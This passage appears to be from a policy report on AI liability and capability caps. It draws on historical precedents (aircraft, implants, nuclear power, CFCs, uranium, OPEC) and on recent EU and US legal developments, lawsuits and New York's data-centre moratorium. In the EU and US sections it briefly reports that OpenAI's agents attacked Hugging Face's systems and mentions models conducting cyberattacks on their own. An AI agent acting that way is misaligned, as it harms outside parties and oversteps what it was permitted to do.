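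The clearer change was in which companies were willing to build planes. Cessna stopped making piston aircraft in 1986, and its chief executive called exposure to lawsuits "the sole reason". It began making them again soon after the act passed. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) reports that during the gap Cessna still spent almost $25 million a year defending lawsuits, at least one of them over a plane that was 47 years old. Cessna had to pay for those lawsuits whether or not it built new planes, so a better reason to stop was that each new plane could bring decades of further claims. Similarly, an AI developer that stopped publishing open-weight models could still face claims over those it had already released, while each new release would expose it to more.

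In 1987, the three main manufacturers put their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 for each plane they built. The figure was this high partly because sales had fallen. The whole industry paid about $210 million in claims and legal costs in 1986. That would have been about $12,000 a plane at 1978's output of 18,000, but the industry was now building a tenth as many, so it was ten times as much.

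GAO's experts also blamed the decline on recessions, the repeal of a tax credit, fuel prices, waning interest in flying and a large stock of used planes that could last 30 years. They rated the act the most important reason for the recovery, but also credited a strong economy and new schemes for sharing ownership of business aircraft. GAO had no comparison group, and six experts' rankings can't separate these causes. Judging by long-run shipments, liability for old planes seems to explain only a small part of the original fall. In 2025, 31 years after the act passed, American factories shipped 2,316 airplanes, according to the General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *General Aviation Aircraft Shipment Report* (2026). That is about 13% of the 1978 figure. Makers remain liable for a plane's first 18 years, which may explain some of the rest of the fall.

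The effect on flying is easier to isolate. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared planes that had passed the 18-year limit with similar planes that hadn't. The manufacturer had fixed a plane's design long before, so any change at 18 had to come from the owner or pilot. Owners who could no longer sue flew less, particularly at night, and filed more flight plans. A later version of the study found that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, mostly because of changes in how much and how people flew, according to Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013). After the act, then, manufacturers made more new planes and owners flew old ones less. A rule that protects AI developers from lawsuits could likewise increase the number of models while making customers more cautious about using them.

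### Medical implants and the effect on research

Vitek went bankrupt in 1990 after its jaw implants began to break apart in patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million. It stopped selling material for any permanent implant, and other large suppliers did the same. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

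Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured how the withdrawal of material suppliers affected new inventions. They compared American patents in implant technologies with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which were at the centre of the lawsuits, so that the result would reflect the loss of materials. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, implant patenting was 36% lower than expected from the comparison group, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew.

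Implant makers may also have feared lawsuits against themselves, and patients may have lost confidence in implants. Foreign firms that sold in the United States faced the same courts and patients but could more easily buy materials elsewhere. Patenting by American firms fell relative to theirs, which supports the supply explanation. In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo counted patents and regulatory approvals, so the study doesn't show how many implants hospitals bought or at what price.

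Prices would have shown little of the effect anyway, because many implant makers could not have got the supplier back at any price. By one estimate, sales to implant makers were 0.005% of what suppliers earned from the same materials in other industries, and the possible losses were many times larger than those sales. A frontier AI developer could be in a similar position if hospitals accounted for a tiny share of its revenue but a large share of its lawsuits. It might refuse to serve hospitals and continue all its other work, including research. Nvidia and the cloud companies are much less likely to withdraw from AI, because they earn far more from it than DuPont did from implants.

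Across industries, liability has often increased research. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s by how much they spent on liability insurance. Research spending tended to rise with liability costs at low and moderate levels, but to fall when those costs were very high. At the average level, liability raised research as a share of sales by about 15%. Firms with risky products may need both more research and more insurance, so a comparison between firms can't fully establish that liability caused the increase. But a 2017 study by Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical devices fell when American states made doctors harder to sue. A likely reason is that doctors at risk of a lawsuit pay more for devices that prevent injuries.

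In their most recent work, Luo and Galasso found that when patients sued over a type of medical device, the defendant and other firms making that type introduced fewer new products. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and patenting did not slow. If AI developers reacted the same way, liability would delay releases without slowing the research that produces more capable models.

Philipson, Sun and Goldman argue that when the American drug regulator already demands more safety than lawsuits would, liability raises the price of a drug without making it safer. By the same reasoning, if an agency required stricter precautions of AI developers than the courts did, strict liability would mainly reduce output. Supporters of limits might welcome the reduction, but customers would pay higher prices.

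### Nuclear power behind a liability cap

Congress limited liability for nuclear power before the industry existed, whereas the vaccine and aircraft acts came after those industries had shrunk. Companies that wanted to build reactors said in the 1950s that they would not risk bankruptcy over a single accident, and a government study in 1957 estimated that a very bad one could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. The Price–Anderson Act of that year capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. Private insurers would pay the first $60 million and the government the rest. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments required from all reactor owners after an accident, and the cap is now about $16 billion.

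The cap on liability may have been necessary to start the nuclear power industry in the United States, but it was not enough to keep it growing. The country went from no commercial reactors to more than 100 by 1990, when they supplied about a fifth of its electricity. But utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered none for about 30 years, even though the cap remained in force. Construction costs had risen, electricity demand was growing more slowly, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to stricter regulation.

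No study has a good comparison for this case, because there was no commercial nuclear industry before the Price–Anderson Act and other countries with reactors adopted their own caps. Economists have instead estimated what the cap is worth to a reactor's owner. Dubin and Rothwell, in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price–Anderson Liability Limit* (1990), put it at about $60 million per reactor per year in the early decades. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office put it at $600,000. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the first figure comes to about 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour, enough to affect which reactors get built, and the second to less than a hundredth of a cent. The estimates differ partly because the law changed, but mostly because they rely on different guesses about the chance of a catastrophe. Estimates of how liability would affect AI output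 would depend on similar guesses.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a version of this system for AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable for catastrophes, and they would have to carry insurance up to a cap. Trout thinks a cap much above $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. A supporter of limits could read that as a reason to set the cap very high. Trout also credits the nuclear industry's insurers and its own inspection body with improving safety, and describes how the inspection body once got two senior executives dismissed by taking its warnings to their company's board. But reactor owners had a strong shared interest in preventing an accident anywhere, because one accident could shut them all down. AI companies will inspect each other as seriously only if they believe a disaster at a rival could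 shut them down too.

### Apps after Europe's data protection law

The nearest digital case, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is a privacy regulation rather than a liability rule. Since May 2018 it has required companies to ask for consent before using many kinds of personal data and to protect the data they hold. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47%. The number of successful new apps also fell, by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. This suggests that the law also reduced the supply of apps people wanted. Janßen and colleagues used a model of the market to estimate that the law would reduce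 total app use by about 31% in the long run.

The law applied to any app with European users, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison. In a critique published by the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns argue that Google caused most of the exits through its first large purge of outdated and low-quality apps. The number of apps in Google's store started to drop in late March 2018, about two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost about 8% of its apps before the law and 10% in the quarters after it, with no sudden fall. Downloads from Google's store rose by about 16% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018.

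The critique suggests that one third is much too high an estimate of the law's effect, though the law probably had some effect. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, so these shares could be too low. The rise in downloads also shows that use can increase while the number of products falls. A costly licensing rule might have the same effect on AI if most customers already used the largest companies' models.

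### CFCs: a cap that mostly held

Chlorofluorocarbons are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first required rich countries to halve production and use, and later amendments required them to stop by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. World production fell from about a million tonnes a year when governments signed the protocol to almost zero.

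A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont resisted giving them up less than it might have, partly because it could sell the replacements. Poorer countries received money from a shared fund to convert their factories, and treaty members could not trade CFCs with non-members. Nearly every government therefore had something to gain by joining. When Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline, other governments restricted its exports and later paid to close its plants.

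Banning production while millions of old machines still needed CFCs created a black market. In the United States, owners of older cars wanted the gas for their air conditioning, and a federal tax of $5.35 a pound in 1995 made legal supplies expensive. A smuggler avoided about $160 in tax on a standard 30-pound cylinder. Smugglers labelled new gas as recycled, which the ban allowed, or declared that it was only passing through the country. Customs officers in Miami reportedly found that CFCs were second in value only to illegal drugs among smuggled goods, and national estimates were 10,000 tonnes a year or more. Smuggling weakened the cap for several years but did not defeat it. Courts sent some smugglers to prison, but the trade faded mainly because Russian production ended and owners scrapped their old cars.

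More serious cheating came after the worldwide ban. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (2018) that annual emissions of CFC-11 had been about 13,000 tonnes higher since 2012. Old foam and refrigerators leak some CFC-11, but at a slowly declining rate, so the rise pointed to new production. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the rise to eastern China. Eighteen Chinese foam makers had admitted to investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government raided factories, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

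The cheating therefore went on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it, and ended within about two years after that. This delay was acceptable for the ozone layer, which responds to the total released over decades. The same delay would be a poor result for an AI limit if five years of secret training were enough to build the system it was meant to prevent.

### Uranium and plutonium: limits with inspectors

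A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large plants and specialised equipment that few countries can build. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Inspectors aim to detect within a month the loss of about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The treaty does not account for all of the difference, since many governments had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally or little wish for a bomb.

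Inspectors in Iraq checked only the sites its government declared, so throughout the 1980s they missed a secret nuclear weapons programme that came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained wider powers, in countries that accepted them, to visit undeclared sites and test dust for traces of uranium. In 1992, by contrast, inspectors did find that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration, but no government was willing to accept the consequences of forcing it to comply, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

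The 2015 agreement with Iran came closest to the production caps proposed for AI, because it limited uranium enrichment without banning it. Iran could keep up to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and run about 5,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. In return, other governments lifted sanctions, and Iran could still import reactor fuel. Negotiators chose the limits so that Iran would need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. That would leave time to detect and respond to a violation.

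The IAEA reported that Iran kept to the uranium limits until after the United States withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran passed the 300-kilogram limit in July 2019. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Inspection worked while the deal was in force, but the agreement failed because a new US administration ended the sanctions relief Iran received for complying.

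These limits also bind mainly countries without nuclear weapons. The treaty lets five countries keep their weapons, and governments have discussed a worldwide ban on making weapon material since the 1990s without agreeing on one. An AI limit would have to bind the two leaders, the United States and China, so the success of nuclear inspections in smaller countries is weak evidence that such a limit would work.

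### Oil: a cap that members could see through

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has set production quotas for its members since 1982 to keep oil prices up. Jeff Colgan found in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that its main members exceeded their quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009, by about 10% on average. Countries also didn't cut output noticeably when they joined. Colgan concludes that OPEC rarely restrained its members, with the partial exception of Saudi Arabia.

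Cheating on the quotas was well known, since tankers are hard to hide and OPEC tracks members' output with outside estimates rather than their own reports. But OPEC can't fine a member, so the main punishment was for Saudi Arabia to raise its own output and push the price down. Saudi production fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to just over 2 million in the summer of 1985 while other members exceeded their quotas. Saudi Arabia then raised its output, and the price fell from nearly $30 a barrel to about $10 in 1986. The lower price hurt countries that had kept to their quotas as well as those that had cheated.

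Producers outside OPEC got much of the benefit of its restraint. High prices in the 1970s made drilling worthwhile in Alaska and the North Sea, and led buyers to save fuel or switch to gas, coal and nuclear power. OPEC's share of world oil production dropped from about half in the early 1970s to under a third in 1985. Members also manipulated the quota system. After they began to discuss basing quotas partly on reserves, several reported huge increases in reserves without announcing matching discoveries.

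Producers have kept to quotas better when they had little to gain by breaking them. In 2020, when the pandemic reduced demand and storage tanks were filling up, OPEC and its partners agreed to cut output by nearly 10 million barrels a day and came close to doing so. An AI company would have much to gain by exceeding a cap, since falling costs keep raising the profit on each extra unit.

### The conditions under which caps held, and AI's position

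The table sets AI beside the three cases. For uranium, it uses the Iran agreement while all parties were taking part.

| Condition | CFCs | Iran's uranium, 2016–18 | OPEC oil | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few can make the good | Yes | Yes | No | Yes for advanced chips; less so for models |
| An acceptable substitute exists | Yes | Yes, for reactor fuel | Only slowly | Existing models for many uses; nothing for the frontier |
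| Outsiders can see cheating | Yes, after years | Yes, quickly | Yes | Large data centres are visible; what runs in them is not |
| The penalty costs the enforcer little | Yes | Fairly little | No | Only against countries that depend on others' chips |
| Members gain by staying in | Yes: trade and aid | Yes, until 2018 | Yes, but more by cheating | Not yet |
| A small violation does little harm | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the danger |
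| Did the cap hold? | Mostly | Yes | Rarely | |

AI does best on the first condition, especially at the factory, where TSMC and ASML hold a stronger position in advanced chips than DuPont ever did in CFCs. This advantage weakens further along the chain, because a stolen or published model can spread without any factory, and better methods let a developer train an equally capable model on fewer chips. Neither CFCs nor uranium has this problem, since refrigerators still need about as much gas, and bombs about as much uranium, as they did ten years ago.

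AI differs from CFCs mainly in that it has no replacement product. DuPont could stop making one chemical and sell another to the same customers. A developer told to stop at a given capability can still sell its existing models, and most customers might accept that for a time. But investors have paid for much more capable systems, and a government that wants a military advantage won't accept an existing model as a substitute. Limits that restrict only research and leave commercial use alone come closest to the CFC case, because companies would at least keep their revenue.

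Violations would be harder to detect for AI than for any of these goods. Illegal CFCs left a trace in the air thousands of kilometres away, and uranium enrichment leaves particles that a cloth can pick up. A data centre gives off heat and draws a great deal of power whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore need access to the chips or to company records, as they had to the centrifuges in Iran.

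Access would still not be enough unless someone were willing to penalize cheating. Smaller countries depend on chips from the United States and its allies, so the threat of losing them could work much as the trade ban on CFCs did. If the United States or China cheated, the other would most likely start racing again, which is how Saudi Arabia has punished cheating and would end the limit for everyone. An agreement would be sturdier if both countries would lose a benefit by leaving, but the Iranian case shows that an election can end such a benefit.

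How much these weaknesses matter depends on the purpose of the limit. If the aim is to slow job losses or the growth in electricity use, a cap can miss 10% of production and still mostly succeed, as the CFC ban did during the years of smuggling. If the aim is to prevent superintelligence, one hidden project could defeat it, and the cap would have to meet the standard negotiators set for Iran's nuclear program, which was a year between the first violation and the first bomb.

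## Evidence from the AI market: liability, insurance and customers

AI developers are facing their worst lawsuits while legislators are still writing the rules, whereas vaccine and aircraft makers faced theirs after decades of sales. The evidence from AI therefore covers only a few years, when companies' liability was weaker and less certain than it is about to become in Europe. The largest change in the law takes effect in the European Union on 9 December 2026, and its effect on output cannot yet be observed.

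### Europe's new rules on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Anyone injured by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Under the directive (Council of the EU, 2024), a firm that puts its own brand on a chatbot counts as the manufacturer even if the chatbot runs on OpenAI's model, and OpenAI could be liable too if the model was the defective part. Neither firm can use a contract to limit its liability to the victim. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or its European representative, which partly solves the problem that local courts can't reach some foreign developers.

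The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect when the victim has shown that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In the earlier theoretical example, developers stopped taking care when fewer than half of victims could prove their case, so these rules could improve safety even if they hardly changed prices.

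This still falls short of the strict liability of economic theory. A product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If courts expect no more than a careful developer can achieve, victims will bear the remaining harm and the effect on output will be close to that of a negligence rule. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, which is a generous defence for a technology that its own makers can't fully explain. Finland will continue to exclude this defence and Germany will keep it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

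The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) mentions this gap alongside a warning from the American bank JPMorgan Chase, which said in October that customers who gave an AI agent their login details would bear any resulting losses. The directive also excludes business data, so it would not have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents attacked its systems.

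A late correction changed the new rules to cover products marketed after 8 December instead of 9 December. Models already on sale stay under the old rules, but developers replace models so often that this exemption won't matter for long.

National delays matter more. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three member states that had put the directive into national law, twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany passed its law in October (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Until a late country passes its law, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company and has to rely on the old law.

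The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove. It expected the directive to increase output, adding an estimated €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the European AI market, because clearer rules would reduce the uncertainty that was holding companies back. It nevertheless withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

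Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament now want a new version, while the centre-right says the AI Act is enough. One of the Greens, Kim van Sparrentak, wants the new version to cover the testing and development of AI. That would affect research much more directly than the Product Liability Directive, which exempts a manufacturer that never put its product on the market or into service.

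Companies could respond to European liability by keeping products out of Europe. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected most multinational firms to stay, because the market is large and demand for some of the affected products is fairly inelastic. They also expected firms to sell some of their EU-compliant products elsewhere, to avoid the cost of maintaining two versions. Both predictions are plausible for liability, but firms have delayed or withheld products in Europe for other legal reasons. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation, and Apple postponed its AI features, citing competition law. Apple released the features there the following year.

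### American bills in both directions

Liability for AI in the United States comes mostly from state courts applying ordinary negligence and product liability law. California's legislature passed SB 1047 to go further, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and let the state's attorney general sue those that failed. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) favors rules that apply to large developers as companies, and warns that rules on the use of AI can hold back developers indirectly by raising their customers' compliance costs.

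A narrower California law, AB 316, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers and users of an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system acted on its own. In 2025, Rhode Island legislators considered but did not pass a bill that would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the system, much as Weil proposes.

Of two bills introduced in Congress in 2025, one would expand AI developers' liability and the other would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, from a Democratic and a Republican senator, would let injured people sue developers under a federal product liability law. The RISE Act would protect developers from liability when a doctor, lawyer or other professional made a mistake while using their system, as long as the developer had published enough about how the system worked. The professional would then bear the damages alone, so the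 bill could make developers more eager to sell and professionals more reluctant to buy.

The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 strengthened the case for wider liability. Sam Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate leaders that would give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The draft would also override state AI laws, so its effect on total liability depends on whether victims could still sue under state law. The senators had not published the text.

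In October, Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Several senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face both civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Four months before releasing her draft, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a three-year ban on states passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

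None of these federal proposals has become law, so a developer deciding today whether to train a risky model can't know what it would owe if the model caused a disaster in 2028.

### Products that changed after lawsuits

Ross Intelligence, a start-up that sold AI for legal research, is the clearest case of an AI company that closed because of a lawsuit. Thomson Reuters sued it in May 2020 for copying material from its legal database. Ross shut down in January 2021, before the court had decided whether it was liable. It said the case had drained its money and kept investors away. The court rejected its main copyright defence four years later, in February 2025.

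Larger companies have changed products instead. Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed product liability claims to go ahead. Other families sued too. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18, who by its own count made up less than a tenth of its users. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The company had also been under pressure from the government. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry in September 2025, and the day before the announcement two senators had proposed banning such chatbots for minors.

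Another family sued OpenAI in August 2025 over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later. Teenagers could still use ChatGPT, and its weekly users rose from about 700 million in August to 800 million in October.

Lawsuits against AI music generators restricted the product and raised its price. Record companies sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. When Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, Udio stopped letting users download the songs they made. A month later, Suno settled with Warner and agreed to replace its models with ones trained on licensed music, and to allow downloads only to paying customers, up to a monthly limit.

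Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it kept selling all its models.

Like DuPont when it stopped supplying implant makers, Character.AI gave up customers who brought it little revenue and a large share of its legal risk. None of these lawsuits led a frontier developer to stop training models, and most concerned copyright or the safety of children. They are weak evidence of how a developer would react to liability for a major cyberattack, because no court has yet imposed such liability.

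### Whether customers hold back

Before proposing its AI Liability Directive, the Commission surveyed European companies about obstacles to using AI. Among those that planned to adopt AI but hadn't yet done so, 43% named liability for damage, more than any other external obstacle. Surveys like this probably exaggerate the effect of liability, since a company risks nothing by ticking a box and can blame the law for a delay that has several causes. According to Eurostat, the share of EU businesses using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, even though the directive meant to reassure them was never adopted.

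An experiment by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and colleagues gives better evidence of cause and effect. They randomly assigned American managers to read about different kinds of AI regulation, including a reminder that existing injury law applies to AI. Managers who read about regulation gave more weight to safety and other ethical issues, but said they would adopt AI in fewer parts of their business. The managers stated intentions and risked no money, so the effect in real companies could be much larger or smaller.

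Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people to act as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, compared with about 73% when an AI system had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. Using AI can therefore raise doctors' legal risk, but only when they disagree with it. That risk could lead them to avoid AI or to follow it too readily.

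In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. About one in five used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and about one in eight for help with diagnosis. This is consistent with liability steering doctors towards safer uses, but AI was also better suited to paperwork at the time.

AI vendors have acted as if the risk of liability were deterring customers. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI assistants and to pay any damages. It said customers had been asking about the risk. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises within about four months, generally at no extra charge.

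Offering customers a free promise of legal protection makes sense mainly when the vendor understands the risk better than they do, and they overestimate it or can't judge it. Some customers must therefore have been hesitating, though it is unclear how many, and later vendors may only have been matching Microsoft. Customers also had to meet conditions, such as leaving the vendor's content filters on. The promises covered intellectual property but not physical injury or most other harm, which suggests that vendors either saw less demand for protection there or were less sure they could afford it.

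### Insurers step back, and a few step in

Many companies bought AI tools when their ordinary liability policies had no terms on AI, so they had a reasonable chance of being covered. Insurers have begun to remove that cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and claims such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some professional and management liability policies, which applies to any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI.

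The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies, although AIG said it had no plans to do so yet. A single faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, which insurers find much harder to bear than one large claim.

A company whose policy has such an exclusion can carry the risk itself, buy separate cover or do without the AI. The market for separate cover is small. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a start-up backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling a policy in 2025 for losses from AI that performs worse than it did at the start. It might pay, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% and the company had to compensate a customer. Insurers mostly set premiums for these policies case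 by case and don't publish them, so outsiders can't tell how much this cover adds to the cost of using AI.

Frontier developers have found insurance even harder to get. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of what Anthropic paid the authors. The newspaper also reported that both companies had considered using investors' money to pay future claims. The shortage evidently did not stop either from building larger models. If the law had required them to insure against catastrophes, as Weil and Trout propose, the same shortage could have severely limited output.

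### The size of the effect so far

Anthropic's settlement, which equalled a third of its 2025 revenue, gives a rough idea of how heavy liability would affect a frontier developer. The settlement was for past copying, so it gave Anthropic no reason to raise its prices. If Anthropic instead had to pay a third of its revenue in damages every year, for harm that rose with use, it might raise its prices by a third to cover them. Customers would then use about 13% less if the price elasticity of demand were −0.5, and about 27% less at the −1.11 that Demirer and colleagues estimated. With the cost of a given capability falling 13-fold a year, its price would return to the original level in about six weeks.

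Most AI services have faced much lighter liability than that. The products that companies withdrew or restricted, such as chatbot companions for teenagers and song downloads, make up a small part of the market. Liability has therefore probably reduced total AI use by a few percent at most, and slowed frontier research by less.

Growth figures can't confirm this estimate. If use grew 4.6-fold a year, as capacity for running AI agents recently did, a liability rule that cut use by 10% would delay its growth by only 25 days, which would be undetectable without a comparison group. Changes in prices, model quality, regulation and public opinion would have larger effects over the same period.

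Germany will apply the new rules before Austria does, but comparing the two countries would probably reveal little about the rules' effect on most developers. Developers usually release a model across the EU at once, so they would set its price and safeguards with the strictest large country in mind. Researchers are more likely to find an effect among local firms that sell AI under their own brand in only one country.

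## Evidence from data centre moratoria

A freeze on building data centres directly limits the capacity to run AI, whereas liability affects AI output through prices. On 14 July 2026, New York became the first American state to impose such a freeze. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to protect electricity customers and water supplies and said little about slowing AI, but her order and the earlier local freezes are the first legal limits on AI capacity in a leading AI country.

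### New York's pause

Under Hochul's Executive Order 62, New York's environmental department must stop work on applications to build or expand any data centre that can use 50 megawatts or more. Hochul said the pause would last up to a year. The order has no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause ends when another state department finishes a study of how data centres affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

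By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid, including more than eight gigawatts requested in 2025. State officials worried that utilities would pay for new lines and power plants, that some of the data centres would never open, and that households would have to cover the cost. The order's other reasons, summarised in ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62*, include strain on water supplies, noise and the state's clean energy targets, but none concerns what AI systems might do.

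Developers still have several ways to build. The order doesn't cover applications that the department declared complete before 14 July, permits from local governments, or sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) adds that developers can still get routine state permits, which officials grant without using their own judgment. The law firm suggests that clients consider shrinking a project below 50 megawatts.

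The order's research exemption could matter most for frontier AI. It gives quantum computing and biomedicine as examples, but the list is open-ended, so a developer could argue that a data centre used mainly for training experiments also qualifies. If a court agreed, the order would block data centres that serve customers but allow those used for training experiments, which most worry people who fear losing control of AI.

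New York had four hyperscale (very large) data centres running in July and 39 applications pending, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale Data Centers*. Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk* lists three of the largest plans: 500 megawatts in Genesee County, 300 in Onondaga County, and 138 at a former coal plant on Cayuga Lake, which could grow to 400. Only one of the 51 large projects then waiting for a grid connection, some of them factories, was under construction. The order therefore mostly affected planned data centres and interrupted little construction.

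TeraWulf is still pursuing its Cayuga Lake project. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026) reported in July that the order would affect the project, but *VICTORY* (2026), a press release from local campaigners on readMedia, said in November that this was still unclear. TeraWulf now plans one building instead of four, with up to about 300 megawatts and a cooling system that would not routinely take water from the lake. It aims to submit the new plans in February. Without routine water withdrawals, the project may need fewer of the state permits that Hochul froze.

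The town of Lansing could be a bigger obstacle to TeraWulf than the state. Its board voted 3–2 in November to ban data centres. However, *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026) explains that a protest by the owners of at least 20% of the affected land can raise the vote required to three quarters of the board. Landowners have submitted a protest, and if it is valid, the ban needed four votes and has failed.

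Another company, the owner of a bitcoin mine on Seneca Lake, wants 200 megawatts of extra grid power to turn the mine into a data centre, Misdary reported in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (2026). State officials would not say whether the order's pause covered such a conversion and said they had not yet received an application for it.

New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. The Responsible Data Center Development Act would impose a one-year freeze on state permits for new data centres of 20 megawatts or more, the same threshold as in the federal moratorium bill. It would also create separate electricity and water rates for large data centres and set energy and labour standards for sites above 5 megawatts. Projects already under construction could continue.

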